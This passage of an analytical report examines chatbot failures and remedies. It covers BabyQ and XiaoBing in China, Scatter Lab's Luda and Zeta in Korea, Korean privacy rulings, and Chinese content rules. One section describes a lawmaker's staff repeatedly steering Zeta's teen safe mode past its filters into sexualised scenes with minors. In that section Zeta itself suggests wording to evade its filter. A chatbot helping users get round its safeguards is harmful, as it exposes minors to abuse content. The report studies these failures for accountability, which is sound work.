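Turing Robot did not tell the press why BabyQ had answered as it did, but it apparently changed the answers within two days. The Financial Times reported that on Wednesday 2 August 2017 the test version on the company's website still answered "No" when asked whether it loved the Communist Party. On Friday reporters asked the bot on the company's website a similar question several times, and it replied, "How about we change the topic", according to Reuters' *Chinese chatbots re-educated to answer sensitive questions about the country* (2017). It also deflected questions about Liu Xiaobo, an imprisoned Nobel laureate who had died of cancer the month before, and about Taiwan. Two days earlier, when asked about Taiwan, it had said that it did not know yet.

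These two tests are the closest the Chinese case comes to comparing one bot before and after a repair. The comparison is rough because different newsrooms ran the tests and quoted single replies rather than whole conversations. A bot that picks at random among several replies could also have given both answers without any repair, though the repeated refusals on Friday make that unlikely.

### A filter in front of an unchanged bot

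The new reply probably came from a filter that detects a listed word in the user's message and sends a prewritten sentence, much like the editors' replies in XiaoBing. Turing Robot already had a long list of sensitive words, so it may only have had to extend the list or turn it on for the website. Staff could also have written new answers to a few particular questions, with much the same result.

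Neither repair changes the bot's disposition, meaning how it tends to answer on a subject however the user words the question. The stored sentences and any trained model stay the same, so the bot can give an offensive answer again when someone asks without using a listed word. Reuters' questions named the Party, Taiwan and Liu, which are the kind of words a list catches. Asking BabyQ about officials who send their families abroad, one of the grievances in its earlier definition of patriotism, would have been a better test. If BabyQ had repeated the old definition, that would have shown that only the filter had changed. Turing Robot could conceivably have retrained the bot in two days, but a retrained bot would more likely have given several different replies than one stock phrase.

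The headline's word "re-educated" has less support in XiaoBing's case. Late on Friday a version on WeChat answered questions about Chinese politics by saying it was "too young to understand", and when the reporters raised Taiwan it replied, "What are your dark intentions?" Reuters gives no earlier answers from the WeChat version for comparison, so XiaoBing may have been avoiding politics there for years. When the reporters asked for China's population, XiaoBing gave no number and replied that this was the nation it loved most deeply. A rule triggered by the country's name or an ordinary error in choosing a reply could have produced that answer.

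Wang Qingrui, an independent internet analyst, told Reuters that having to consider the authorities' rules was pushing AI "to a new level". The replies Reuters collected don't support his claim, because they change the subject, which takes less understanding of a question than answering it.

After the bots were taken off QQ, people could still talk to BabyQ on its developer's website and to XiaoBing on WeChat. XiaoBing later returned to QQ, and by September 2018 BabyQ's name was in use again, possibly for a bot that ran on Microsoft's technology. Reuters did its test before either return, so the test cannot show what the bots told QQ users afterwards.

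### Scatter Lab's change of course

Within a week, Scatter Lab went from defending Luda to promising to destroy it. On Friday 8 January 2021, its chief executive, Kim Jong-yoon, argued that the bot was a work in progress and, like a human, would take a while to socialise properly, The Korea Herald reported. He thought the bot's gender made little difference to the harassment. He said Luda was female because the development schedule had put that version first.

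Scatter Lab called Luda "a childlike AI", which again compares a chatbot to a person growing up. The comparison does not fit how Luda worked. A child who says something cruel can learn from the reaction, but Luda probably learned nothing from its conversations with the public, so any improvement would have had to come from Scatter Lab's staff. Women in their twenties had written Luda's sentences to people they knew, so these were not a beginner's attempts at speech either.

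On the afternoon of Monday 11 January the company suspended the service and apologised for Luda's discriminatory remarks. According to Buaeri's *AI 'Iruda' Service Temporarily Suspended*, the company said it had filtered discriminatory terms as it found them during the beta test, had already dealt with the known cases, and was adding newly discovered expressions and keywords. A longer list of terms would still have missed "Yuck, I really hate them", because it contains no slur.

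In the same statement, Scatter Lab said its privacy policy covered the use of the Science of Love messages, but regretted that users had not clearly understood the policy. It said it had removed names, nicknames, email addresses, and all numerals and English text. This would remove phone numbers, but street or bank names written in Korean script could remain.

On Friday 15 January the company gave up on repairing the old system. It would discard the database and the models, as Koo also reported, once the PIPC and the Korea Internet & Security Agency had finished investigating. The delay was reasonable, because deleting the data in January would have destroyed the investigators' evidence. Scatter Lab still denied that anything could leak. In a statement that The Korea Times carried, it argued that the database consisted of separate sentences and that the model had learned only patterns of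 dialogue. Separating the sentences makes it harder to link one person's messages, but a sentence that contains somebody's full name and workplace reveals as much on its own as it did in the conversation.

The company said it was deleting the data because users were anxious. The promise addresses the complaints about privacy better than the complaints about hate, because a new bot made from other couples' messages, with their full consent, could have the same prejudices.

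### The plan for a new Luda

By August 2021, Scatter Lab said it had erased all the databases and conversations it had collected in developing Luda, according to *Lee Lu-da 2.0* (Chea, 2021), an interview with Kim and a product manager. The article offers no outside confirmation. To confirm the claim, an inspector would have had to search the company's servers and backups for copies of both the messages and the model.

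Kim planned to use conversations from Science of Love again. The company had changed the app's terms and was asking users for new permission to use their conversations. He said it was also removing identifying details more strictly than the government suggested, with regular evaluations by outside experts. These measures address users' consent and privacy, but not what their conversations express.

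The larger change was that Luda would say only "completely new sentences". In Kim's example, the bot might learn from "I'm still doing this" and say "I'm working hard", using the database only for hints. This describes either a generative chatbot or a retrieval-based one with a generative model that rewrites the sentences it retrieves. Either design makes it much less likely that a stranger will receive a sentence someone once sent to a partner. It gives weaker protection against prejudice, because the bot can express the same attitude in new words, for example by turning "I really hate them" into "I can't stand them".

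To deal with the attitude, Scatter Lab planned to have three people judge whether each item of data was discriminatory, using a guideline drawn from government guidance and research on AI ethics. If each checker independently judged 90% of the items correctly, a majority of the three would be right about 97% of the time. But colleagues are likely to share some blind spots, which a vote doesn't correct. Kim himself recognised that "I don't like that person" is harmless in most conversations but discriminatory in some, so checkers would also need to see the message it answers.

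He also blamed the weakness of the word list on the small scale of the first pilot test. About 2,000 people tried the bot over six months, while 820,000 used the released version. (Choi and Hong's study gives 1,500 testers, and press reports in January gave about 750,000 users.) A test with 2,000 people would miss a fault that affects one user in 5,000 about two times in three, and after release that fault would reach about 160 of the 820,000 users. A larger test would help, and so would testers who deliberately try to provoke the bot.

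Kim disputed some of the evidence that Luda had leaked personal information. He said that 19 of about 20 controversial screenshots were either manipulated or "mosaics", which presumably means that someone had pixelated part of the image. Only manipulation would count against a screenshot, because a person who posts a picture of a stranger's address has good reason to blur it. Scatter Lab could have used its logs to show which images were false.

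Scatter Lab released the rebuilt Luda in 2022. Kim's plans had included expert advice on ethics and a beta test with members of the public, but no target, such as a maximum share of offensive replies, that outsiders could use to judge the result. To interpret a percentage from a beta test, they would also need to know how many replies were judged, what counted as offensive, and whether the testers were trying to provoke Luda, since almost any bot would look safe with friendly testers.

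Luda was in service in September 2023, when KISO, Korea's internet self-regulation body, announced an ethics guideline for chatbots. KISO (2023) calls it the first such guideline from a private organisation in the country and lists Scatter Lab on its technology committee, along with Naver, Kakao, SimSimi and TUNiB. Member companies apply the guideline voluntarily and base their own policies on it. It is unclear whether Luda is still running in 2026.

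### Zeta and the return of learning from users

Scatter Lab has since moved to a different kind of product. In April 2024 it launched Zeta, a service where people design fictional characters and act out stories with them. "We could not afford another mistake," Scatter Lab's in-house lawyer, Ha Joo-young, told Moon (2025) in *This is the AI chatbot captivating 1 million Korean teens*.

Zeta runs on Spotwrite-1, a small language model that the company built and keeps retraining. Users often see two replies and pick one, and the company uses their choices to train the model. Zeta therefore learns after release. By the company's account Luda did not, so the popular story of a chatbot shaped by its users fits Zeta's design better than Luda's. The product lead, Jung Ji-su, told Moon that what matters is whether a reply feels emotionally engaging. If many users prefer a cruel or sexual reply to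 a dull one, training on their choices will favour such replies even if nobody intends an attack. This is a risk of the design, but Moon's article has no before-and-after comparison to show whether it has happened.

The business also depends on holding people's attention. Kim said in The Korea Herald's *Zeta gains traction in Japan, eyes US expansion* (January 2026) that an ad-funded service works only if users stay highly engaged, because every reply costs money to compute. Scatter Lab had reported revenue of 22.9 billion won ($15.6 million) for the first eleven months of 2025, and an operating profit.

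Zeta's early safeguards resembled Luda's. Asia Economy's *'Zeta' with AI Character Conversations Reaches 1 Million Users* lists keyword filtering and a three-strikes policy in October 2024. The following April, a reporter for Asia Economy's *Mainly Used by Teens and Young Adults* found that swearing and vulgar language were rampant on the service, which was open to anyone aged 14 or over. In Moon's report of September 2025, the newspaper's testers easily nudged a shy transfer student character into erotic though not explicit exchanges. Ha admitted that the filters were imperfect and said no system could be flawless with 2.3 billion conversations a month. She probably meant messages, since 900,000 monthly users would otherwise have had about 2,500 conversations each. At that volume, a filter that let through one harmful message for every 100,000 messages sent would let through 23,000 a month.

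The most demanding outside test came from the office of Hwang Jung-a, a member of South Korea's National Assembly. Her staff tried Zeta's "safe mode", the setting for teenagers, and obtained scenes of sexual violence, exploitation and blackmail involving underage characters, according to Segye Ilbo's *청소년 유해 대화 우려에…제타, 하루 3시간·월 10만원 제한*. A detection model blocked about 200 messages, but some safeguards failed after repeated attempts. The article does not give the total number of attempts, so readers can't calculate a failure rate from it. The staff were trying to get round the filter, so they tested whether users could steer the chatbot into producing such scenes.

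After a block, Zeta suggested wording that would get past the filter. The filter, which is separate from the model, stopped particular messages, but the model would still continue the scene. The test of Zeta showed this gap directly, whereas with BabyQ one can only infer that the bot behind the new replies was unchanged.

Edaily's *제타, 미성년 성적 유해 논란…청소년 하루 3시간·월 10만원 제한 추진* (2026) presents Scatter Lab's October 2026 measures as a response to this controversy. When the system repeatedly detects harmful talk in the same story, it now warns the user, then suspends the conversation, then resets it. The company planned to extend this to everyone in safe mode by 18 October. By the end of the year, it also planned to reduce unsuitable plot turns as the model writes the story, train the model to refuse requests for ways round the filter, and add a detector that takes account of context. It promised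 monthly tests in which people deliberately try to break the safeguards. Of these measures, the change to the model comes closest to addressing the model's own tendencies, which a filter does not alter.

ZDNet Korea's *韓 캐릭터챗 쌍두마차, 청소년 이용에 안전장치 건다* (2026) reported that limits on teenagers' use, of three hours a day and 100,000 won a month, were to follow within the year. Adults who verify their identity can use a freer mode, and the service refers people who repeatedly mention suicide or self-harm to counsellors. A daily limit reduces how much a teenager reads without changing what the characters write. It also requires the service to know which users are teenagers. Scatter Lab told Hwang that 380,000 of Zeta's 1.48 million monthly users, about a quarter, were 19 or under. A year earlier, Moon had reported an estimate that most were under 20.

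Lawmakers did not get to question Kim about any of this. A parliamentary committee called him as a witness in 2025, but the hearing broke down before his turn, according to ZDNet Korea. In October 2026 he missed hearings of two committees because of trips abroad.

In early November new users could no longer download Zeta from Apple's App Store. Existing users could keep using the app, and the web version stayed open. According to ZDNet Korea, Scatter Lab confirmed that it was in talks with Apple but gave no reason. ZDNet Korea thought Apple's stricter rules had probably played some part. Apple had just announced a minimum age rating of 18 for apps that offer romantic or sexual conversation with AI companions. ASCII's *AIキャラチャット「zeta」がApp Storeから消えた？* (2026) reported that downloads had stopped in Japan too. Edaily reported that on 17 November Scatter Lab announced a safety team led directly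 by Kim. The team therefore has access to the person who makes the decisions, but that person also has to keep users engaged.

Enforcement has been a problem with other rules too. Since January 2026 Zeta has required users to create only original characters. Scatter Lab promised to delete copies of a Japanese entertainment agency's virtual performers after the agency complained in October, but journalists could still find many characters based on other agencies' performers, according to ITHome's *韩国 AI 聊天服务 Zeta 陷版权争议*.

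### What each remedy closes and costs

The companies' remedies affect different routes from people's words to a bot's reply.

| Remedy | Used or planned for | Route it closes | What it leaves open | Cost to ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the bot offline | XiaoBing and BabyQ on QQ; Luda | All four, while the bot is off | The same data and model on its return | No service |
| Filter messages or replies | BabyQ's website, probably; Luda; Zeta | None at the source | Indirect wording; harmless words that offend in context | Evasive answers to innocent questions |
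| Delete the database and model | Luda | Old training data and response database | The next bot's data; steering | Loss of a familiar character |
| Rebuild with newly composed replies | Luda | Word-for-word reuse of stored sentences | Attitudes in the training data; steering | A long wait and a changed character |
| Penalise repeated attempts | Zeta | Some steering | Early attempts; harmful replies nobody sought | Lost conversations after false alarms |

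None of these measures prevents a bot from learning bad habits from its users after launch. Luda probably did not need that protection in January 2021, but Zeta does. Its developer would have to check which user choices the model is trained on, or compare each retrained model with the previous one before release.

Withdrawing a chatbot is the surest remedy, but also the harshest for users who did nothing wrong. Kim told Chea that many users had written to the company after the suspension, including one who said Luda had wished them a happy birthday "when even my parents didn't". Kim chose which letters to quote, and he was arguing for a relaunch. But most of the conversations that researchers collected from the Luda forum were friendly or unremarkable, and the suspension ended these along with the abuse.

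A filter inconveniences each person less, but the people it affects may be the ones it is meant to protect. Changing the subject whenever someone writes "lesbian" keeps a bot from insulting lesbians, but also from talking to them about their lives. To prevent the insults without blocking the conversation, the developer has to judge the message and the reply together, which takes more computing and human labelling than a word list.

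## What the Korean regulator and court found

Outsiders could check few of Scatter Lab's promises, but a regulator and a court examined how the company had obtained and handled the messages used to build Luda. Neither ruled on what Luda said about minorities or on what users said to Luda.

According to Future of Privacy Forum, press reports prompted the PIPC to open its investigation on 12 January 2021, the day Luda went offline. Civic groups also filed a complaint with the commission that month. The Korea Herald's *AI chatbot mired in legal dispute over data collection* (2021) reports that they suspected Scatter Lab of using people's messages for purposes those people had not agreed to. The commission consulted industry, lawyers, academics and civic groups before deciding the case at a plenary meeting on 28 April.

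### Eight violations

The commission found eight violations of the Personal Information Protection Act and ordered Scatter Lab to pay 103.3 million won, then about $92,900. The total included a surcharge of 55.5 million won and administrative fines of 47.8 million won, according to Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021). South Korea had never before penalised an AI company for indiscriminate use of personal data. Jo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* lists the company's violations in each service, which add up to eight if the failure to inform people and obtain their consent counts as one.

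| Where | Violation |
|---|---|
| Text At and Science of Love | Collecting data from children under 14 without a guardian's consent |
| Text At and Science of Love | Using information about people's sex lives without separate consent |
| Text At and Science of Love | Keeping the data of members who had left |
| Text At and Science of Love | Neither destroying nor separately storing the data of members inactive for over a year |
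| Text At and Science of Love | Failing to inform people clearly and obtain their consent |
| Luda | Collecting data from children under 14 without a guardian's consent |
| Luda | Using KakaoTalk messages beyond the purpose for which the company had collected them |
| GitHub | Publishing messages with details that could identify people |

Five of the eight violations concern the two earlier apps, and most of those would have been violations even if Scatter Lab had never built a chatbot. They came to light because people asked where Luda's sentences came from.

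The finding about sex lives fits Oh's argument that Luda could respond to sexual requests because couples had already supplied the words. It doesn't prove the argument, since users might have given the apps this information directly and not in their messages.

Yonhap gives the number of children as 48,000 for Text At, 120,000 for Science of Love and 39,000 for Luda. The total is 207,000, though a child who used two of the services may be counted twice. Scatter Lab set no age limit for the apps, and none of the three services checked ages.

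The 39,000 children had talked to Luda, so the commission must have looked at data the company collected from Luda's users as well as from the apps. But none of the violations Jo lists concerns feeding those users' messages back into the bot. That makes what the chief executive said slightly more credible, though the children's data may have been only account details.

Scatter Lab said it would carry out the commission's corrective orders and was taking steps to restrict its services for children under 14.

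### Why "new service development" was not consent

Scatter Lab argued that users of Text At and Science of Love had agreed to the use of their data for Luda. The apps' privacy policies listed "new service development" among the purposes of data collection, and the company treated anyone who logged in as having agreed to them. It counted Luda as a new service.

The commission rejected this mainly because users could not have foreseen how their messages would be used. Someone who submits messages to Science of Love to find out whether her boyfriend likes her might expect a "new service" to be a better score or another relationship test, but she would hardly expect it to send a stranger on Facebook a sentence she had written to him. *Case Study of the AI Chatting Service's Violation of the PIPA* (Park, 2021) reports that the commission doubted users had agreed to any new service that could reveal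 their conversations to other people. The commission also thought that such vague wording limited people's control over their information and exposed them to harm they could not predict.

The Act generally lets a company use personal data only for the purpose it stated when collecting the data. Training and running Luda was a new purpose, so using the messages for it without valid consent was a violation, however carefully the company handled them.

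Park, a partner at a law firm, explains that companies write such clauses in abstract terms because they often have the data before they know what they will build, and can't easily ask everyone again once they know. But users can't foresee a specific use from an abstract purpose, so their consent is likely to be invalid. Scatter Lab later asked Science of Love users for new permission, which shows that asking again is possible, at least for those who still use the app.

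New permission from the apps' users would not cover the people who had written to them. A KakaoTalk conversation is written by at least two people, and the boyfriend in the example may never have opened Science of Love. The commission's reasoning, as Park and Jo report it, deals only with the users' consent.

### Names, addresses and the files on GitHub

The commission found that Scatter Lab had left names, numbers and addresses in the training data. The company said it had cleaned the response database, but some details apparently remained there. Daum News' *Civic groups file petition over human rights violations by chatbot Luda*, a Korea Herald article from February 2021, reports that many people complained of seeing their real names and addresses in conversations with the bot. The commission established that Luda sent strangers sentences from private conversations, but the accounts of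 its decision don't mention it confirming that any particular reply named somebody. Yonhap's opening sentence, which has the company penalised "for leaking a massive amount of personal information", therefore goes further than the findings it reports, most of which concern the company's own use of data without permission.

The clearest case of publication was on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. From October 2019 to January 2021, Scatter Lab let anyone download AI models and 1,431 KakaoTalk messages from the site. The messages contained 22 given names and 34 place names, and showed people's sex and whether the two speakers were friends or lovers.

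The English accounts disagree about how specific the place names were. Future of Privacy Forum describes them as "excluding districts and neighborhoods", while Jo says they were at district and neighbourhood level. Park's Korean text supports Jo. A neighbourhood narrows the search for a person far more than a city does. Leaving out the surnames gave little protection, because nearly half of all Koreans are called Kim, Lee or Park, and a given name therefore identifies someone much more than a surname does.

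Even these small numbers suggest how hard the cleaning was. If each name appeared in a different message, about one message in 65 contained a name. At that rate, a database of 100 million sentences would contain about 1.5 million names. The GitHub messages may not have been typical. They had probably already been partly cleaned, since the commission treated them as pseudonymised data and faulted the company for the information it had left in.

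The rule that Scatter Lab broke on GitHub came from a reform of South Korea's main data laws. KLRI's *Personal Information Protection Act* (2011) lists the reform's amendment to the Act under February 2020, four months after the files went up. The violation was presumably leaving them there once the rule applied.

### The dispute over pseudonymisation

Pseudonymisation mattered because it offered Scatter Lab a way to use data without consent. Article 28-2 of the Act, printed in English as *Special Cases concerning Pseudonymized Information*, lets a company process pseudonymised data without consent for statistics, scientific research or archiving in the public interest. If the company shares this data with others, it must leave out anything that could identify an individual.

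Scatter Lab could use this exception for Luda only if the messages were pseudonymised and building a commercial chatbot counted as scientific research or another permitted purpose.

Scatter Lab's argument about the purpose had some basis. Park reads the reform as allowing companies to pseudonymise data to develop new services, which is what Scatter Lab was doing. Some of the company's fiercest critics read the law the same way and objected to it. Lee Gwan-ju, in *Preventing the Abuse of Artificial Intelligence Technology*, quotes civic groups as complaining that the reform had "broadly allowed the commercial use of personal information without consent".

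The condition about the data was harder to meet. A developer can delete the column of names from a spreadsheet, but chat messages have no such column. A program can find most phone numbers by their format, but "I'll wait outside your mum's pharmacy, the one by the station" contains no name or number, and anyone who knows the pharmacy knows whose mother it is. Park considers it very difficult in practice to find and remove every such detail. He suggests that the authorities should not punish a company that misses some without intent or gross negligence, but concedes that businesses would still struggle to judge how thorough they have to be. His suggestion would not have helped Scatter Lab, because the commission found that the company had taken no measures to remove identifying details from its training data.

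The commission's chair, Yoon Jong-in, said the debate had been more intense than ever and that "even the experts did not agree". He is not reported to have said which experts he meant or what they disagreed about. Given the state of the law, they could reasonably have disagreed about either condition, and about how much cleaning is enough.

A later case suggests how strictly Korean courts treat partly anonymised data. Ahn's *전국 개농장 지도에 항의전화 쏟아졌다* (2026) describes a list of dog farms that a member of parliament obtained from a ministry and gave to an animal protection group. She had cut each farm's name to its first character, but most of the names were the owners' own, and the addresses remained. The group worked out the full names and published a map. The appeal court held that the shortened names were still personal data and upheld awards of 100,000 won to each of 20 farmers. The group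 has appealed to the Supreme Court. The GitHub messages had much the same weakness, because the company had removed part of the name and left part of the location.

### The lawsuit

People whose messages Scatter Lab had used began a civil case before the commission reached a decision. The Korea Herald reported that around 400 people had filed suit on a Friday in January 2021, but it also quoted their law firm as saying that the firm would close applications that day. The newspaper may have mistaken the recruitment of claimants for the filing.

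The day before, they had asked the Seoul Eastern District Court to make the company preserve its database as evidence. Without the database, a claimant could hardly prove that it had contained her messages. It is unclear whether the court granted the request. By August 2021, Scatter Lab was saying it had erased everything.

The court ruled on 12 June 2025, almost four and a half years after Luda went offline. Wooyoung Lee (2025), in *South Korean AI developer ordered to compensate victims in privacy-breach class action*, describes the plaintiffs who won as chatbot users. The Korea Herald's account fits users of Science of Love and Text At better, because the claim concerned data that Scatter Lab had used to build the bot. Some people may have used both the chatbot and the apps.

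According to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*, the court found that the company had not obtained clear and meaningful consent. Scatter Lab argued that it needed no consent because it had pseudonymised the data sufficiently and the training was scientific research. The court rejected both arguments. The exception in Article 28-2 requires both conditions, so Scatter Lab would have to win on both to rely on the exception on appeal.

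The court awarded between 100,000 and 400,000 won per person (about $73 to $290), and the company had appealed by mid-July, according to Wooyoung Lee's *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit* (2025). The awards probably varied with whose data the company had used and how intimate the data were. No appeal ruling had come to light by December 2026.

Scatter Lab could also argue on appeal that the claimants suffered no real damage. On 4 December 2025 the Supreme Court ruled on a case in which hackers had taken the email addresses and passwords of some 400,000 members of a website. Lee Sang-woo's *해킹으로 개인정보 유출* reports that a member who sought 300,000 won for his distress got nothing, because the Act does not make a company pay where there has clearly been no damage, and anxiety alone is not enough. The ruling helps Scatter Lab less than it first appears,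 because the website had encrypted the passwords and reported the theft promptly, leaving mainly an email address exposed. Luda's claimants had lost control of what they had written to people close to them, and Scatter Lab itself had used those messages.

Park had also asked in 2021 whether copying a message to train a model might infringe the author's rights, since a message can be a copyright work. Hogan Lovells files the judgment under copyright as well as privacy, but describes no ruling on copyright.

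### Small penalties and larger awards

The commission's penalty comes to about 172 won, or roughly 15 US cents, for each of the 600,000 people whose messages Scatter Lab used. The lowest court award is about 580 times that amount, and the highest about 2,300 times.

This was not unusually lenient compared with other Korean cases. Asia Today reports a similar gap at Modetour, a travel company from which a hacker stole names, phone numbers and other data in 2024. *Customer Data Leaked from Alipay* (Sung, 2026) describes how KakaoPay passed customers' information to the Chinese payment company Alipay for five years. In June 2026 a court upheld the penalty on KakaoPay because its customers could not be said to have consented.

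| Company | People affected | Regulator's penalty | Penalty per person | Civil award per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scatter Lab | 600,000 | 103.3 million won | 172 won | 100,000 to 400,000 won, under appeal |
| Modetour | 3.06 million | 757.2 million won | 247 won | 100,000 won |
| KakaoPay | 40.45 million | About 6 billion won | About 150 won | Not reported |

Scatter Lab's penalty per person was ordinary, though this is only a rough comparison because the regulator does not set penalties by the number of people affected. The court awards against the company ranged from ordinary to high. Asia Today describes 100,000 won as a common award for large leaks and cites cases from 2014 and 2016 in which claimants received that amount. Modetour's customers argued unsuccessfully that courts had settled on the figure 15 years ago and that it was now too low.

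A large award per person may cost the company little if few people sue. If all of the roughly 400 claimants of January 2021 had received the maximum, Scatter Lab would have owed 160 million won, not far above the regulator's penalty. If all 600,000 people had received the minimum, it would have owed 60 billion won, more than 2.5 times its revenue for the first eleven months of 2025. Most had little reason to sue. Asia Today points out that court fees and lawyers' bills make a long case over such sums a heavy burden for an ordinary person.

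### The complaint about hate speech

The commission could not act on Luda's insults under the data protection law, and full consent to the use of personal data would not have prevented them. The men who sent Luda sexual abuse also broke no rule that the commission enforces.

On 3 February 2021 five civic groups, including the coalition campaigning for an anti-discrimination law, asked the National Human Rights Commission of Korea to investigate and to recommend compensation for people whose data Scatter Lab had used. They also proposed audits and impact assessments for AI systems, a right to refuse automated decisions, stricter rules on pseudonymised data, and an equality act that would let the state regulate discrimination by AI.

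The commission dismissed the complaint on 30 July. Lee Gwan-ju reports in *Human Rights Commission "Cannot Investigate Hate Speech"* that it decided it could not investigate Luda's hate speech because Luda is not a person. Critics accused the commission of avoiding the question.

The reason is true but weak, because Scatter Lab could have discriminated by releasing the bot even if the bot itself could not be a culprit. The commission had a better reason in its own rules. The Human Rights Commission Act, which UNHCR reproduces in English, lets a victim or anyone who knows of a violation complain, but it limits the commission's powers to investigate. Asia Economy's *Human Rights Commission Dismisses Petition Over Yoo Simin's Remarks About Seol Nanyeong* describes how the commission applied those limits in December 2025 to an author's allegedly sexist remarks about a politician's wife. The commission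 held that only a state institution can commit a human rights violation in this sense, and that discrimination requires somebody to suffer a disadvantage.

The complaint about Luda would probably have failed those tests even if the commission had looked at the company. Scatter Lab is a private firm. A lesbian user whom the bot insulted was hurt, but she would have had to show that the insult also put her at a disadvantage, for instance by giving her a worse service than other people. She could conceivably have argued that a companion bot that expresses disgust at its user is a worse companion, but the commission's reasoning meant that nobody had to make that argument.

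The complaint may have had some effect on policy. The commission was still considering whether to take up the subject as a policy task when it dismissed the complaint. It has since recommended guidelines on the development and use of AI, as Asia Pacific Forum's *NHRCK recommendation* notes, but a recommendation gives a user no remedy against a company.

### What Korean law would require now

South Korea has added several rules since 2021, most of which would have affected Luda's data more than its opinions.

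The AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies to tell people when a service uses generative AI. It places heavier duties on "high-impact" systems in fields such as health care, hiring and lending. Scatter Lab had always presented Luda as an AI, so a notice would have changed little, and a companion chatbot is not clearly a high-impact system. The original Luda may not even count as generative, because it selected sentences that people had already written. Zeta and the rebuilt Luda more clearly count as generative because they compose their replies.

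One of the civic groups' requests has partly become law. Since 15 March 2024, people can refuse a fully automated decision that seriously affects their rights or duties, or demand an explanation of it, according to a note by the law firm Hwawoo, *자동화된 결정에 대한 조치기준 행정예고* (2024). These rights could apply to a rejected loan application, but would not apply to a chatbot's insult, because it doesn't decide anything about the user's rights or duties.

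Penalties for data leaks are also rising. Asia Today reported in May 2026 that the PIPC planned to introduce, that September, punitive surcharges of up to 10% of revenue for companies with repeated or serious leaks. Ten percent of Scatter Lab's revenue for the first eleven months of 2025 would be about 2.3 billion won, 22 times what it paid in 2021. But the new surcharge is for leaks, and the company's main offence was using data without permission. The GitHub files come closest to a leak, and with 1,431 messages they might not count as a serious one. The commission can already impose far larger penalties. PIPC's *What's New* lists a record 624.681 billion won for data breaches at Coupang, an online retailer, about 6,000 times Scatter Lab's penalty.

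In 2021 the commission also promised AI developers a privacy checklist and on-site consultations, and it now offers privacy guidelines for people who use generative AI.

The law is becoming more permissive about using old data to build new AI. On 20 August 2026 the National Assembly passed an amendment that lets companies develop AI with personal data they have lawfully collected, beyond the purpose they originally gave. According to Shin & Kim's *개인정보 보호법 개정안 국회 정무위원회 통과* (2026), industry had complained that pseudonymised recordings and images were often too poor to train a good system. In 2021 Park had considered temporary exemptions to solve the same problem. He concluded that they were better suited to restrictions imposed by the state than to the rights of individuals, and called for legislation.

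Whether the amendment would have allowed Luda depends on how its conditions combine. PIPC's *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed at the National Assembly* (2026) says a company may use the data if pseudonymised or anonymised data would make development difficult, or if AI development in the public interest needs the personal data. If either condition is enough, Scatter Lab could have argued that removing every personal detail from chat is impractical. But the same press release presents the whole measure as serving "the public interest", and if a company must always show that, Scatter Lab would have struggled to justify a flirtatious companion.

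Some of the messages would not have qualified under either reading because the company had obtained them unlawfully. It had collected children's data without a guardian's consent and information about sex lives without separate consent. To use the rest, Scatter Lab would have had to disclose the practice in its privacy policy, add stronger safeguards and submit the plan to the commission. For sensitive data, it would also have had to assess the risks and plan how to reduce them. In 2020 it relied only on a clause that its users had no reason to notice.

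The amendment takes effect six months after promulgation, in late February 2027 at the earliest. Until then, a company that wants to use old private messages to build a chatbot needs proper consent, pseudonymised data and a permitted purpose, or a temporary exemption.

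## What Chinese rules required in 2017 and require now

English-language coverage mentions no order, penalty or statement by a Chinese authority about XiaoBing or BabyQ, though reporters could have missed a notice published only in Chinese. With no known equivalent of the PIPC's decision on Luda, outsiders have to infer why the bots went offline from the pressures on Tencent.

### An order, a precaution or a product decision

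Someone in government may have privately told Tencent to remove the bots. Tencent may also have acted on its own because it expected trouble, or suspended the two services because they were not working well. Liu left open in 2017 why Tencent removed them, and no later evidence has settled the question.

The only sign of an official instruction is an unconfirmed rumour that internet police had questioned BabyQ's programmers. Tencent's publicity department declined to comment when Radio Free Asia called. The lack of a published order is weak evidence that no instruction was given, because officials can instruct a company by telephone without leaving a public record.

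There is better evidence that Tencent had reason to act without being told to. On 18 July 2017 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, met representatives of Tencent, Baidu and other companies and gave them a list of errors on their platforms. It ordered "immediate cleaning and rectification" of content offensive to the Communist Party or the national image, according to Fortune's *China's Top Cyber Watchdog Is Making More Demands on Tech Firms* (2017). Its examples included an article saying that China had benefited from American help against Japan in the Second World War, and an opinion piece against the death penalty. A bot that called the Party corrupt was surely worse than either, so Tencent hardly needed a separate order about chatbots, which the regulator is not reported to have mentioned. Chinese media reported BabyQ's removal 12 days after the meeting.

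Precaution is the most likely explanation for the withdrawal, though a private instruction can't be ruled out. An ordinary product decision would fit Tencent's promise to resume the services after improvements, and XiaoBing did return, but it would be quite a coincidence for both bots to need maintenance while the screenshots were spreading.

### Tencent's duties in 2017

China's Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 June 2017. It required a network operator that found banned information among its users' posts to stop transmitting it, delete it, keep a record and report it to the authorities. Tencent called the bots third-party services, but that would not have helped it much, because the duty covers what other people publish on an operator's network. Answering "No" when asked about loving the Party was not obviously illegal. The reply about a corrupt and useless system was riskier, and Tencent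 had little to gain by waiting for an official to decide.

On 25 August the regulator issued more detailed rules on internet forums and comment threads, which Norton Rose Fulbright's *China issues new regulations to tighten control on Internet forums* (2017) describes as carrying out the Cybersecurity Law. Rules on online group chats followed on 7 September and took effect on 8 October, according to China Justice Observer's *Administrative Provisions on the Information Services Provided through Online Chat Groups* (2017).

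The group-chat rules covered QQ, where both bots had worked. Companies had to verify users' identities and give them credit ratings. Zawya's *China tightens control of chat groups ahead of party congress* explains that participants who broke the rules would lose points, could lose the right to manage groups, and were to be reported to the authorities. The regulator's principle was that "whoever owns the group should be responsible". Global Voices' *China Makes Chat Group Administrators — i.e. Regular Users — Criminally Liable* (2017) reports that this responsibility could be criminal and extended to politically sensitive messages. A group owner who had installed BabyQ might have been held responsible for its messages, although the published accounts don't mention bots.

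The regulator issued these rules about five weeks after the removals, but there is no evidence that the bots prompted them. The rules applied to every group chat in the country, and the regulator was tightening control of forums and comments in the same weeks, before the autumn's Party Congress. South China Morning Post's *China tightens control of chat groups ahead of party congress* notes that the regulator had already been investigating the big internet companies.

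### The 2023 rules for generative AI

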